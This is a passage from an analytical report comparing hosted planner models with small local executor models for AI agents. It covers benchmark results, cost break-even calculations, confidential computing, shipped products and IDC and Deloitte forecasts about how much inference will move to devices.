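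Belcak and colleagues raise the main objection to their own argument, which is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. Much of their evidence compares different generations. For example, they cite a family of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters that matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. Someone building an agent chooses between small and large models of the same year, so the argument depends on the agent's steps being easy enough that the difference doesn't matter.

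Their evidence also comes mostly from single calls. They cite an 8-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools, but a model can be good at individual calls and still fail a long task. In the OpenJarvis tests described earlier, local models led at calling tools but fell well behind on telecom support.

Training a specialist model also requires many examples of the same kind of task. A company that processes thousands of similar invoices a day has plenty in its logs, but a personal assistant may never receive the same request twice. As with routing, the small model could just as well run in a data centre.

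### Whether the planner or the executor limits results

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the two roles to different models and measured how many tasks each pair completed. It used 84 tasks involving banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and ran each set five times. The planner could look at the environment, but only the executor could act on it. All the models were hosted.

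| Planner | Executor | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.6% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | 72.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 70.2% |
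| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | 48.7% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor. The Gemini Flash pairs support this by a modest margin. Replacing the planner with the older model lowered the score by 31 points, and replacing the executor lowered it by 24. A stronger planner did not make up for the weak executor, since Gemini 2.5 Pro planning for Gemini 2.0 Flash still completed fewer than half the tasks.

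The OpenAI pairs look much better for the split. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, worked as well as GPT-5 as the executor. When GPT-5-nano planned for the stronger GPT-5-mini, the pair lost 21 points. An executor therefore seems to need a certain level of ability for a given set of tasks, which GPT-5-nano had and Gemini 2.0 Flash lacked, and extra ability above that level adds little.

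In a separate test, Dong and colleagues let only the planner keep a record of earlier steps, so the executor worked from the current instruction alone. In seven of nine pairs, scores were at most two points lower than when both models had a record. In the other two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, scores were about 10 points lower. Where the executor can do without a history, it needs little memory for its cache, and memory is one of the main things a laptop lacks.

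Koh and colleagues tested executors that would fit on a phone or a laptop. Their planner, which they call a manager, turns a request into a graph of subtasks. Up to four copies of the executor, or worker, carry out subtasks in parallel, each on its own virtual computer. When a worker finishes, the manager receives its reply and last screenshots, and can then add, cancel or rewrite subtasks, or have the worker continue.

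The comparison of managers used 36 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, with Qwen3.5-4B as the worker. Costs are the amounts the manager's provider charged per task.

| Manager | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None, worker alone | 25.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.3% | $0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | $0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | $0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.7% | $0.24 |
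| Qwen3.6-27B, on the team's own machine | 41.7% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.1% | $0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.3% | $0.37 |

With the best manager, the worker completed 21 tasks, up from 9 on its own. The sample is small, and the gap between Opus and Sonnet is only two tasks. Although GPT-5.4 mini is a cheap model, it cost more per task than Sonnet as a manager and raised the worker's total by only three tasks.

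Opus helped Qwen3.5-9B less than it helped the smaller worker. The 9-billion-parameter model completed 50.0 per cent of the 36 tasks alone and 61.1 per cent with Opus as manager, a gain of four tasks. Someone who can run it locally therefore gets three quarters of the improvement Opus gave the smaller worker, without paying a provider. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 went from 47.2 to 66.7 per cent with Opus as manager.

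On the full benchmarks, Koh and colleagues used that 27-billion-parameter model as the worker and compared two managers, Opus and a second copy of the worker model.

| Benchmark | Worker alone | Same model as manager | Opus 4.6 as manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, 369 desktop tasks | 43.8% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 300 web tasks | 52.2% | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| WebTailBench-v2, 609 web tasks | 20.8% | 23.8% | 29.5% |
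| Odysseys, 200 long web tasks | 8.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

On the long web tasks, nearly all of the gain came from dividing the work and running parts of it in parallel, which the local model could organise by itself. Using Opus to organise the work instead added two points. On OSWorld, the pair closed about a sixth of the gap to Opus 4.6, which scores 72.7 per cent when it does the whole task, although that score comes from a different test set-up. The system also needed more than a laptop. The team ran the worker model on two workstation graphics cards, and each task used 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 16 processor cores for the virtual computers.

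A test with simulated household robots suggests that a planner and an executor may not be enough. In *When Robots Do the Chores*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the work among four parts. A high-level planner divides a request into goals, a low-level planner works out where the objects are and turns each goal into concrete steps, an executor calls the robot's functions, and a critic reviews the work. The system met 24.5 per cent of the goal conditions with 8-billion-parameter models throughout, and 51.2 per cent with 32-billion-parameter models.

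Upgrading only the low-level planner raised the score to 42.8 per cent, compared with 26.3 for upgrading only the high-level planner and 27.1 for upgrading only the executor. The low-level planner uses a detailed record of what the robot has seen, and in a split between a data centre and a device, that record would be on the device. If the same holds for other agents, the step that most needs a strong model also needs the most local information, and a remote planner that writes only broad goals would leave that step to the weak model.

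### Plans that the executor does not follow

An executor may also ignore a good plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models that wrote a plan and then acted with it in their prompt. A run counted as following the plan if it completed the steps in order, even with other actions in between. On three of four benchmarks, fewer than half of the runs did so.

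The models kept to longer plans less often. On a benchmark of simulated chores, they kept to plans of four or five steps in 37 to 50 per cent of runs, and to plans of six or seven steps in 5 to 21 per cent. These figures are approximate because the automatic check agreed with human annotators only moderately, though about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

Plan quality, as judged by another model, was almost unrelated to success, with correlations of at most 0.18. Enforcing the plan mattered much more. When software handed subgoals to the executor one at a time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 84 per cent of the chores, compared with 48 per cent when the whole plan sat in its prompt. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the same change raised its score from 36 to 44 per cent. The same model wrote and executed the plans in these tests, so a weaker local executor might stray further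 from the plan. Software that hands out one step at a time costs almost nothing to run, so it makes sense to add it before paying for a more expensive planner.

Koh and colleagues found that most of a planner's value comes from changing the plan. With the 4-billion-parameter worker and Opus as manager, they varied how many changes the manager could make.

| Plan changes allowed | Tasks completed | Manager's cost per task |
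|---|---|---|
| No plan, worker alone | 25.0% | $0 |
| An initial plan, no later changes | 27.8% | $0.08 |
| A budget of 5 | 47.2% | $0.41 |
| A budget of 10 | 58.3% | $0.46 |

A plan that Opus wrote once and never revised helped with one more task out of 36. This is evidence against the simplest version of the split, in which a frontier model writes the instructions and a laptop then follows them offline.

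### OpenPhone, a phone that hands over to the data centre

*OpenPhone* (Jiang and Huang, 2025) combines a hosted model with a phone-sized one, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained to operate apps from screenshots. Every task starts on the device. Before the first step, a model estimates the task's difficulty and sets when progress checks should begin and how often they should happen. At each check, a model looks for repeated actions, a wrong turn or poor choices. If it finds any of these, the hosted model takes over for the rest of the task.

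The team tested the system on 138 tasks in Android apps.

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model alone | 15.2% |
| The same model with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 56.5% |

The hosted model still performed about 65 per cent of the steps, and calls to it fell by only about 10 per cent. Jiang and Huang attribute this to the small model's limited ability, since it could finish about one task in seven alone and the hosted model had to step in on most of the others.

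The two percentages together point to a further cause. Suppose Gemini alone needs 20 steps for a task. A 10 per cent cut leaves 18 hosted calls, and if those are 65 per cent of the total, Gemini and the phone together take about 28 steps. The phone's ten steps replace only two of Gemini's. The other eight went on checks, work that Gemini had to repeat or undo, and tasks where the phone got stuck before the handover.

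*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) offers a way to judge such results by comparing the share of the performance gap that a combined system closes with the share of the stronger model's extra cost that it incurs. Assigning tasks to the two models at random would make these shares equal, so a useful system has to close a larger share of the gap than the share of the extra cost it incurs. OpenPhone closed 77 per cent of the gap between the small model and Gemini with about 90 per cent of the hosted calls. Sending a random 77 per cent of tasks to Gemini would have given about the same success rate with fewer calls. The comparison is rough because Jiang and Huang measured the 10 per cent reduction in calls on a sample of tasks with several hosted models. MinionS did far better by this measure.

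The difficulty estimate also relied on knowledge that an ordinary user would not have. Its instructions list apps in the benchmark where the small model almost always fails, and recommend early checks or immediate use of the hosted model for them. On 25 tasks in Chrome, Gmail, Reddit and TikTok, the pair succeeded on 64 per cent and its hosted model alone on 56 per cent, a difference of two tasks.

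OpenPhone's result would improve with a newer local model. It would also improve if the system handed the task back to the phone after the difficult part, but the hosted model would then have to detect when that part was over.

### Letting the small model lead

The roles can also be reversed, so that the small model runs the task and asks a stronger one for help when it gets stuck. Anthropic began selling this arrangement in April 2026 as its advisor tool. A consultation works as follows, according to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*:

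1. The executor calls the adviser as it would call any other tool. The call contains no question, because the executor chooses only the moment.
2. Anthropic's server sends the adviser the whole transcript, including the instructions, the earlier steps and the results of every tool.
3. The adviser, which has no tools of its own, returns a plan or a correction. This is usually 400 to 700 tokens long, or 1,400 to 1,800 with its reasoning.
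4. The executor reads the advice, without the reasoning, and continues the task.

The customer pays the adviser's higher price for the transcript and the advice, and the executor's lower price for everything else. This saves money because the adviser writes so little.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without Opus 4.6 as adviser on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software bugs in nine programming languages. With the adviser, Sonnet scored 2.7 percentage points higher and cost 11.9 per cent less per task. BestHub's *How Anthropic’s Advisor Strategy Boosts Sonnet Scores by 2.7%* gives the figures as 74.8 per cent at $0.96 with the adviser and 72.1 per cent at $1.09 without it. Each score is an average over five runs of 300 problems.

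Consulting a more expensive model can lower the bill if good advice prevents wasted rounds. But the run with Sonnet alone allowed reasoning before answering, while the run with an adviser had reasoning switched off and used Anthropic's recommended coding prompt. Some of the saving may come from the missing reasoning tokens.

The gain was larger for a weaker executor. On BrowseComp, which asks questions that take persistent web searching, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 19.7 per cent correctly alone and 41.2 per cent with Opus as adviser. The pair scored 29 per cent lower than Sonnet, which implies a Sonnet score of about 58 per cent, but cost 85 per cent less per task and about a fifth as much per correct answer. Anthropic ran each of the 1,266 questions once.

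The executor has to consult the adviser at the right time. A reminder to do so early raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7 points in one of Anthropic's internal tests. On tasks where the executor would normally have waited until at least its seventh turn, the pass rate was 3 to 4 points lower with the reminder, probably because the adviser had too little information. Anthropic also notes that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the adviser's.

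*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trains the adviser on the executor's past failures. On a public test of 220 finance questions, this raised an agent's score from 52.9 to 56.6 per cent and its cost from $0.93 to $1.14 per question. The same agent at a higher effort setting scored 56.0 per cent and cost $1.81. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.9 per cent at $6.89, though with different software around it.

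All of Anthropic's executors are hosted models, so the transcript never leaves the company's data centres. A laptop that used an adviser in this way would have to upload everything the agent had read, including any private files, and the user would pay the adviser's price for processing it. The local model would still do most of the writing, but it would have no privacy advantage over a hosted agent on tasks where it used the adviser.

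### How the split fails, and the signs

Most of these failures are visible in an agent's logs before they show up in its success rate.

| Failure | Usual cause | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| The executor cannot follow the plan | Steps too broad for a small model, or a whole plan in one prompt | Skipped steps; the same step fails repeatedly |
| Nobody revises the plan | The planner writes it once and receives no results | Attempts to open missing files or pages; success falls steeply with task length |
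| Both models read the same context | The planner receives the full transcript | Hosted input grows as fast as the executor's history |
| Checking costs as much as doing | The planner reviews every step | Almost as many hosted calls as steps |
| Retries and extra tokens | The executor loops or repeats work | More steps per finished task than the hosted model needs alone |

Cutting back on checks is a risky way to save. When Zhu and colleagues removed the critic from their household system, the share of goal conditions met fell from 51 to 29 per cent, and the robots took nearly eight times as many steps to handle objects. But reviews also take time. On Online-Mind2Web, where most tasks are sequential, adding Opus as manager raised the median time per task from 18.5 to 33.6 minutes.

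The most useful single figure is the number of hosted calls per finished task, because every failure raises it. OpenPhone made 10 per cent fewer hosted calls per attempt than Gemini alone, but it finished fewer tasks, so it made about 8 per cent more calls per finished task.

### When retries wipe out the saving

The split works well when the executor succeeds on the first attempt. In Atomic Object's *A Hybrid Approach to Agentic Development with Local Models*, a developer had Claude Opus plan a small blog application, then had it built twice, once by Opus and once by Qwen3.6-27B running locally on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory. Both versions worked the first time, and Opus's build cost an estimated $4.08. On more complex work, the local model got stuck in loops and the developer turned to Claude.

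The 50-round agent described earlier, whose history grows to 100,000 tokens, can show how much failure is possible before the split stops saving money. If the agent wrote 400 tokens a round and Claude Fable 5.1 did everything, the total cost would be $2.60, made up of $1.00 for reading new input, $0.60 for rereading stored input and $1.00 for writing output.

Suppose Fable writes a plan and reviews the work four times, while a local model does the 50 rounds. Fable's five replies, at 1,600 tokens each, cost $0.40. If the local model sends a 400-token summary of each round, Fable's input costs about $0.21 and the attempt costs $0.61. If it sends the full transcript, as Anthropic's advisor tool does, the input costs $1.04 and the attempt $1.44. These figures exclude the cost of the local machine and any surcharge for storing input.

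If the local attempt fails, Fable does the whole task from the beginning. The table gives the average cost at different local success rates.

| Local attempt succeeds | Planner reads summaries | Planner reads the full transcript | Fable alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.87 | $1.70 | $2.60 |
| 50% | $1.91 | $2.74 | $2.60 |
| 25% | $2.56 | $3.39 | $2.60 |

The split saves money only if the chance of success is greater than the cost of an attempt divided by the cost of Fable alone. This threshold is 23 per cent with summaries and 55 per cent with full transcripts. With Opus managing it, Koh and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter worker had a success rate of 58 per cent, which would just pass the higher threshold, but its tasks were much shorter than this one.

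A second local attempt may save little or nothing. If each attempt has a 25 per cent chance of success, retrying before calling Fable brings the average cost with summaries to $2.53, a saving of seven cents. But Radovič and colleagues found that retries often fail for the same reason as the first attempt. If the second attempt is only half as likely to work as the first, the average cost rises to $2.77, which wipes out the saving.

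A slow local machine can eliminate the saving even when the attempt succeeds. Anthropic keeps an adviser's stored transcript for five minutes or an hour, depending on the setting. The local model writes about 5,000 tokens between reviews, which takes seven minutes on a mini PC running a dense 27-billion-parameter model at 12 tokens a second. On the five-minute setting, the transcript would expire before the next review, so Fable would have to read the full history again each time, and a single successful attempt would cost $2.90.

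The calculation also assumes that someone notices when the local model fails. If an agent books the wrong flight and nobody notices, the hosted bill is 61 cents, and the task would look like a success if only spending were recorded.

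## Choosing where the small model runs

Much of the saving in the previous sections came from using a small model, and a small model can run in a data centre as easily as on a laptop. Anthropic's advisor tool already pairs a cheap executor with a stronger adviser, and Anthropic hosts both. Pairing a large planner with a small executor could therefore become normal without any work moving to users' machines. This is the most serious objection to the split claim, and it grew stronger in late 2026 as hosted small models became cheaper.

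### An executor that costs three cents

On 9 November 2026 Meta released a small hosted model called Muse Ember. In *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), Meta describes it as designed for work that agents repeat all day, such as tool calls, coding subtasks and reading long documents, all of which are jobs for an executor. In the same post, the founder of Cline, a coding tool, recommends Ember to teams that want to cut costs by using it as a subagent, a model that does pieces of a larger agent's work.

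Independent tests support this launch announcement. The scores and costs in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), and Meta's running times come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta*. The last row repeats the earlier figures for a device-sized model, which Artificial Analysis also tested in a data centre.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Time per task |
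|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder, Meta's best model | 44 | $6.95 | 18 minutes |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.41 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | $0.60 | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | – | about 29 minutes |

Ember's main weakness is factual knowledge. It answered 21.1 per cent of questions correctly on a recall test, compared with 34.7 per cent for Haiku, mostly because it declined to answer 64 per cent of them. That matters less for an executor, which works from files and search results. In coding, Ember beat Haiku on command-line tasks but scored lower on real engineering work, with 27.2 per cent against 34.9. Artificial Analysis gives Ember 68.1 per cent on a test of business workflows, while Meta reports 37.8 per cent on a test of the same name, perhaps because only one of them gives credit for partly finished tasks.

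Suppose Ember is the executor for the 50-round agent in the previous section. The agent's history grows to 100,000 tokens, and it writes 20,000 tokens. Meta charges $0.10 per million tokens of new input, $0.004 for stored input and $0.50 for output. Each comes to about one cent, so execution costs about 3 cents. The planner, Claude Fable 5.1, reads summaries and costs 61 cents. Replacing Ember with a free local model would therefore save about 3 cents out of 64.

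Buying a machine for the job would not save money. At its measured speeds with gpt-oss-120b, a DGX Spark would need almost ten minutes per task and could finish about 150 a day running continuously. Ember would do the same 150 tasks for about $4.50, while the Spark costs about $4.70 a day over three years, including electricity.

Ember's price could rise. Meta already charges three times as much for requests of more than 200,000 input tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026), and it may have set the basic price low to attract developers. But even at ten times today's price, someone who ran ten of these tasks a day would pay Meta $3 a day, still less than the Spark costs. The main reason to run the executor locally therefore has to be something other than money.

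### Privacy without a local model

A personal agent needs access to email, calendars, documents and messages. Saad-Falcon and Narayan point out that most frameworks for such agents pass all of this through a hosted model. A local model can read it without sending it anywhere, and Ackerman says this is the main selling point for many buyers.

The usual reply is confidential computing, which keeps data secret even from the company that runs the server. Ordinary encryption protects data on its way to a data centre and in storage. But the chip has to decrypt the data to compute with it, and at that point an administrator who controls the machine could read it. Confidential computing closes this gap in four steps:

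1. The processor runs the model in an isolated virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the server's own operating system cannot read.
2. The hardware measures the software inside and signs the result with a key built into the chip. This is called attestation.
3. The user's device compares the signed measurement with a list of software it trusts. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only this virtual machine can open it.
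4. The model answers, and the virtual machine encrypts the reply before it leaves.

Apple runs the best-known service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too complex for a phone. Apple introduced it on its own servers in 2024 and extended it to NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres in June 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements: servers must keep nothing after they reply, technical design and not policy alone must enforce the promises, administrators must have no special access to a running server, attackers must not be able to single out one user, and outside researchers must be able to check the software. Apple publishes the software for inspection, and its devices trust only versions Apple has approved.

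Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone against attackers with privileged access, who may infer secrets from side channels such as a chip's timing or power use. Apple and Google keep a permanent register of every machine in the service. Where a corrupted part could leak data, proof of what software is running must come from at least two independent suppliers. A company that only rents a confidential chip has none of these extra precautions. Apple said in June that the Google servers would reach full protection only gradually, over the summer.

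An analyst quoted in Fierce Network's *Apple tries to prove trust is portable* thinks this lets companies avoid choosing between privacy and large-scale computing. Users would rely on cryptographic guarantees, regardless of who owns the data centre. NVIDIA and Google Cloud (2026) also praise the service, though both earn money from it.

The Stanford group applied the same idea to its split between two models in Secure Minions, which runs the hosted model on an NVIDIA H100 chip in confidential mode. Saad-Falcon and Narayan report that even users with full control of the server cannot read the text. This protects the quotations that MinionS sends to the planner, but it also weakens the argument for a local executor. If a patient's quoted test results are safe in the protected machine, the rest of the record should be safe there too, so a hosted executor could read it.

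The user still has to trust the chip makers and whoever approves the software. A flaw in either could expose many people's requests at once, while a stolen laptop exposes one person's files. The protection also exists only where a provider has built it. Apple seems to think users will see a difference between its servers and Google's. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that iPhones now ask for permission before certain features send data to Google.

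Running the model locally does not guarantee privacy either, because an agent that can read every file and browse the web can leak information wherever its model runs. In *Agents at the Edge* (2026), the analysts Mainelli and Ma cite the open-source assistant OpenClaw as a demonstration of security and control risks.

### Working offline, response time, residency and terms

Unlike a hosted service, a local model works on a plane or during a network outage. The split between a remote planner and a local executor doesn't work offline, because the planner is in a data centre. Downloading a plan before losing the connection helps little, since Koh and colleagues found that an unrevised plan added one completed task in 36. Offline use is a reason to own a local model that can finish jobs alone, such as translating a menu or transcribing a meeting.

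The device has the advantage in response time only for short requests. A DGX Spark reads a 400-token question in about a third of a second and can start answering at once. At its highest setting, Muse Ember takes 6.7 seconds to begin its answer because it reasons first. For live captions or text prediction, even the network delay would be annoying. For an agent, though, fifty trips to a data centre at a tenth of a second each add only five seconds to a task that takes the Spark almost ten minutes.

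Some data-residency rules require certain records to stay in the country, which a domestic data centre satisfies. Others require them to stay within the organisation, which usually leads to a server in the building. Deloitte expects companies to spend more than $50 billion on such equipment in 2026 and prices a server with about eight data-centre chips at $300,000 to $500,000. That is roughly the cost of a hundred $4,000 desktops, but the server can batch everybody's requests. A lawyer who works alone or a small clinic could not justify the expense, so a local machine may be their only practical way to comply.

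The last reason is independence from a provider. A company that hosts a model can raise its price, limit its use or withdraw it, while weights on the owner's disk stay as they are. Ackerman compares the shrinking allowances of AI subscriptions to "shrinkflation". Open-weight models provide much of this independence without a local device, because a customer can move the same model to another host. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support on the servers of American providers. One of Airbnb's assistants handles about 80,000 messages a day between the company and its guests and hosts. Customers of Muse Ember can't move it to another host, because only Meta sells it.

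Each of these reasons applies to some people and jobs. Together they support a market for local models, but they don't show that a typical agent's executor has to be local.

### What companies have shipped

By late 2026 a buyer could choose among several products that combine local and hosted models. They divide the work in different ways.

| Product | On the device | In a data centre | Who chooses the default |
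|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | Two Apple models for everyday features | Three larger models, one of them for agents and complex reasoning | Apple |
| Google's Android | Gemini Nano, for short jobs such as summaries | Larger Gemini models | Google, with the phone maker |
| Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs | Small models for rewriting, captions and similar jobs | The main Copilot chatbot | Microsoft |
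| NVIDIA's RTX Spark laptops | Any open-weight model that fits in up to 128 GB | Any service the owner connects | The owner |
| OpenClaw and Hermes Agent | The agent's software, files and tools | Usually the model | The user |

Apple's choice is the most informative because the company designs the chip, the operating system and the models. According to 9to5Mac (2026), two of Apple's five third-generation models run on the device. Two more, including one for images, run on servers with Apple's own chips. The fifth runs on NVIDIA chips at Google, and Apple uses it for its most demanding work, "like agentic tool use and complex reasoning". *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri also depends on these chips and on a custom model based on Google's Gemini.

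Intel would have the PC do the executor's work, while Apple sends both tool use and hard reasoning to the data centre. MacRumors (2026) reports that both have to run there. Apple's arrangement is closer to routing, in which the phone answers small requests and passes large ones to the data centre. A phone has much less memory than the 64-gigabyte machine in Intel's test, which explains part of the difference. But Apple also sells Macs with plenty of memory, and it has not described a separate division of work for them.

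Some developers are considering the reverse split, with a local planner and a remote executor. One asks about it in *Hybrid assistant architecture (on-device model + server tools)*, a question on Apple's developer site. The model on the phone would work out what the user wants and keep private context, and servers would run the tools. This makes sense when the tools need live data that is already on a server, such as flight times or stock levels.

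Google's and Microsoft's products also run short jobs on the device, as Apple's do. Google introduced Gemini Nano on its Pixel phones in late 2023. Since launching Copilot+ PCs in 2024, Microsoft has required them to have at least 16 gigabytes of memory and a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the processor designed for AI work. By the earlier memory calculations, 16 gigabytes is enough for a dense model of 8 to 14 billion parameters but too little for most agent work.

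The RTX Spark laptops are meant to run larger models locally. Ackerman, who also writes for the PC retailer Micro Center, says the new hardware, better models and better agent software have made local AI practical. NVIDIA has also released PAIR, which pools the computing power of several machines on a home or office network. The most expensive of these laptops cost about $6,000, so developers and enthusiasts will have them long before the average household does.

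Personal agents are easy to miscount as local inference. OpenClaw was the first to become popular, and Hermes Agent is now the default choice for many users, according to Ackerman. People install both on their own computers, and either can use a local model. But Saad-Falcon and Narayan say that these agents gained their large followings using hosted models. The software on the computer usually just manages files and tools, while a data centre does the inference. A Mac mini that runs OpenClaw all day may therefore add nothing to the local share of tokens.

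### Who sets the default, and what they gain

Most people never change a default setting, so the company that sets the default has a lot of influence over where models run. Mitchell expects much of the competition to be over the routing software that chooses between the device and the data centre.

Apple saves money whenever it keeps a request on the phone, because the owner pays for the electricity and has already bought the chip. Each request sent to Google's servers costs somebody money. Local features also give owners of older phones a reason to upgrade. Apple therefore benefits from keeping small requests local, as long as poor answers don't damage its reputation.

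Google gains from both routes, as it controls Android and supplies Apple with servers and model technology. Microsoft sells Windows and rents out data centres, and NVIDIA sells chips for both laptops and data centres. A company such as Anthropic, which sells hosted models and has no operating system, is more exposed because it never receives the questions that a phone answers by default.

The owner of the operating system also has an advantage over makers of agents because it decides which software may read messages, open files or act in other apps. Mainelli and Ma expect trust and control over these permissions to decide who wins. An agent from another company could have a better model but be less useful because it can't see the user's calendar.

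### How much work has moved so far

In an April 2026 presentation, Mainelli and Ma of the market research firm IDC conclude that the AI features built into the hardware of the first generation of AI devices "didn't shift much inference from the cloud". They say this is because operating system makers promised more than they delivered, software developers did not adopt NPUs, the cost savings have not appeared, and hosted models remained far better.

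Mainelli and Ma give no percentage and do not say how they reached their finding. The finding is still fairly credible, because IDC sells research to device makers, who would have preferred the opposite result. Their reasoning about cost also agrees with the earlier calculations.

There is no published count of local use, and hardware sales are the nearest substitute, but a poor one. Deloitte notes that people bought hundreds of millions of phones and PCs with NPUs in 2025, and cites a Gartner forecast that AI PCs would make up 31 per cent of the PC market by the end of that year. These figures cover machines that could run a model, but a customer may have bought one for its battery life. The House committees' examples of American companies that use Qwen and similar models are also poor evidence of local use, because at least one of the companies, Airbnb, runs the models on rented servers.

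Spending on data centres shows no sign of a shift to local devices. The companies that run the largest clouds spent $156.1 billion on buildings and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI had forecast $155.1 billion for the quarter, and it projects $770 billion for the whole year and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

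That spending does not prove that inference is staying in data centres. Part of the money pays for higher memory prices, and part of the capacity goes to training and research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its computing power for experiments. Cloud companies also build years ahead, so today's spending reflects earlier expectations. Their plans still suggest that the people with the most money at stake don't expect devices to take over their data centres' work by 2027.

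### The forecasts of IDC and Deloitte

IDC and Deloitte appear to disagree about the future, but their forecasts answer different questions.

| | IDC, April 2026 | Deloitte, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Devices and data centres will share the work | Data centres and companies' own servers will do almost all AI computing |
| Period | No date | 2026 |
| Measure | None given | Computation, including training |
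| Basis | Arguments about agents, without figures | Limits of NPUs, estimates of market size and other firms' forecasts |
| Likely interest | Sells research to makers of devices and chips | Advises companies on technology, including data centres |

Mainelli and Ma think agents give devices a second chance. Sensors, identity and personal files are already on the device, so it could monitor activity and coordinate several agents while data centres handle the heavy reasoning. In response to the objection that hosted models keep getting cheaper, they ask whether prices will fall fast enough, and add that response time and the difficulty of moving large amounts of data still favour sharing the work. Muse Ember, which came out seven months later, suggests that prices can fall fast. The forecast has no date or threshold, and almost any mixture of local and hosted use would count as hybrid, so no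 result could refute it.

Deloitte predicts that inference will account for about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025, and that nearly all of it will run on large data-centre chips or on expensive servers that companies own. It argues that NPUs can handle only simple jobs. This leaves out machines that run models on their graphics processors, such as Macs and the DGX Spark, though these are probably too few to change the total. Deloitte's spending forecast may already be too low. It expected AI data centres to cost $400 billion to $450 billion in 2026, and the largest cloud companies spent over a third of that in one quarter. Their total, however, includes buildings and equipment for other purposes.

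Measuring computation instead of counting requests also favours data centres. Deloitte cites an NVIDIA estimate that long reasoning takes more than 100 times as much computation as a simple request. If devices answered 90 per cent of requests, all simple, and data centres answered the rest with long reasoning, devices would do only about 8 per cent of the computing. Deloitte's forecast could therefore be right even in a year when phones answered most questions. NVIDIA sells the chips that do the long reasoning, so its estimate may be too high.

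The two firms agree about the recent past, and neither expects devices to replace data centres. They disagree about when devices will matter, and only Deloitte has named a year.

### Why local use and data centres can grow together

When something gets cheaper, people often use so much more of it that they spend more in total. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this for coal in 1865, after better steam engines had led Britain to burn more of it. Whether it happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price:

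spending after ÷ spending before = (price after ÷ price before)^(1 − ε)

Here ε, the price elasticity, is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose the price of a token falls to a tenth. If ε is 1.3, people use 20 times as many tokens and spending doubles. If ε is 0.7, they use five times as many and spending halves.

Every split task needs a hosted planner, so running more of them also creates more hosted work. The split cut the charge for Fable on the 50-round agent from $2.60 to $0.61 when the local attempt succeeded. Anthropic would therefore earn more from a user who ran more than about 4.3 times as many tasks as before. A developer who leaves agents working overnight could easily do that, but somebody who wants help with a dozen emails a day has no extra tasks to run.

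Published figures suggest that demand is strong but don't measure ε. Prices at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI. In a commentary summarised in *The Epoch Brief*, two of its researchers estimate that demand for tokens is now growing about tenfold a year, while data centres' capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold. Some of the growth in demand comes from better models and new customers rather than lower prices. Epoch AI warns that supply and demand are hard to compare directly and that such commentaries are informal.

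If the estimate is roughly right, both devices and data centres have plenty of room to grow. Suppose data centres can just meet demand today. A year later, demand would be ten times as high and capacity three to four times as high. Devices would have to process 60 to 70 per cent of all tokens to fill the gap, and data centres would still process three to four times as many tokens as they do now. Higher prices and usage limits would probably suppress some of the demand instead. Still, the shortage would help device makers sell local models and give cloud companies a reason to keep building data centres.

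Demand for easy tasks may still run out, and lower token prices would then not increase sales. Data centres would then depend on harder work continuing to appear, as it has so far in programming.

### Control over downloaded models

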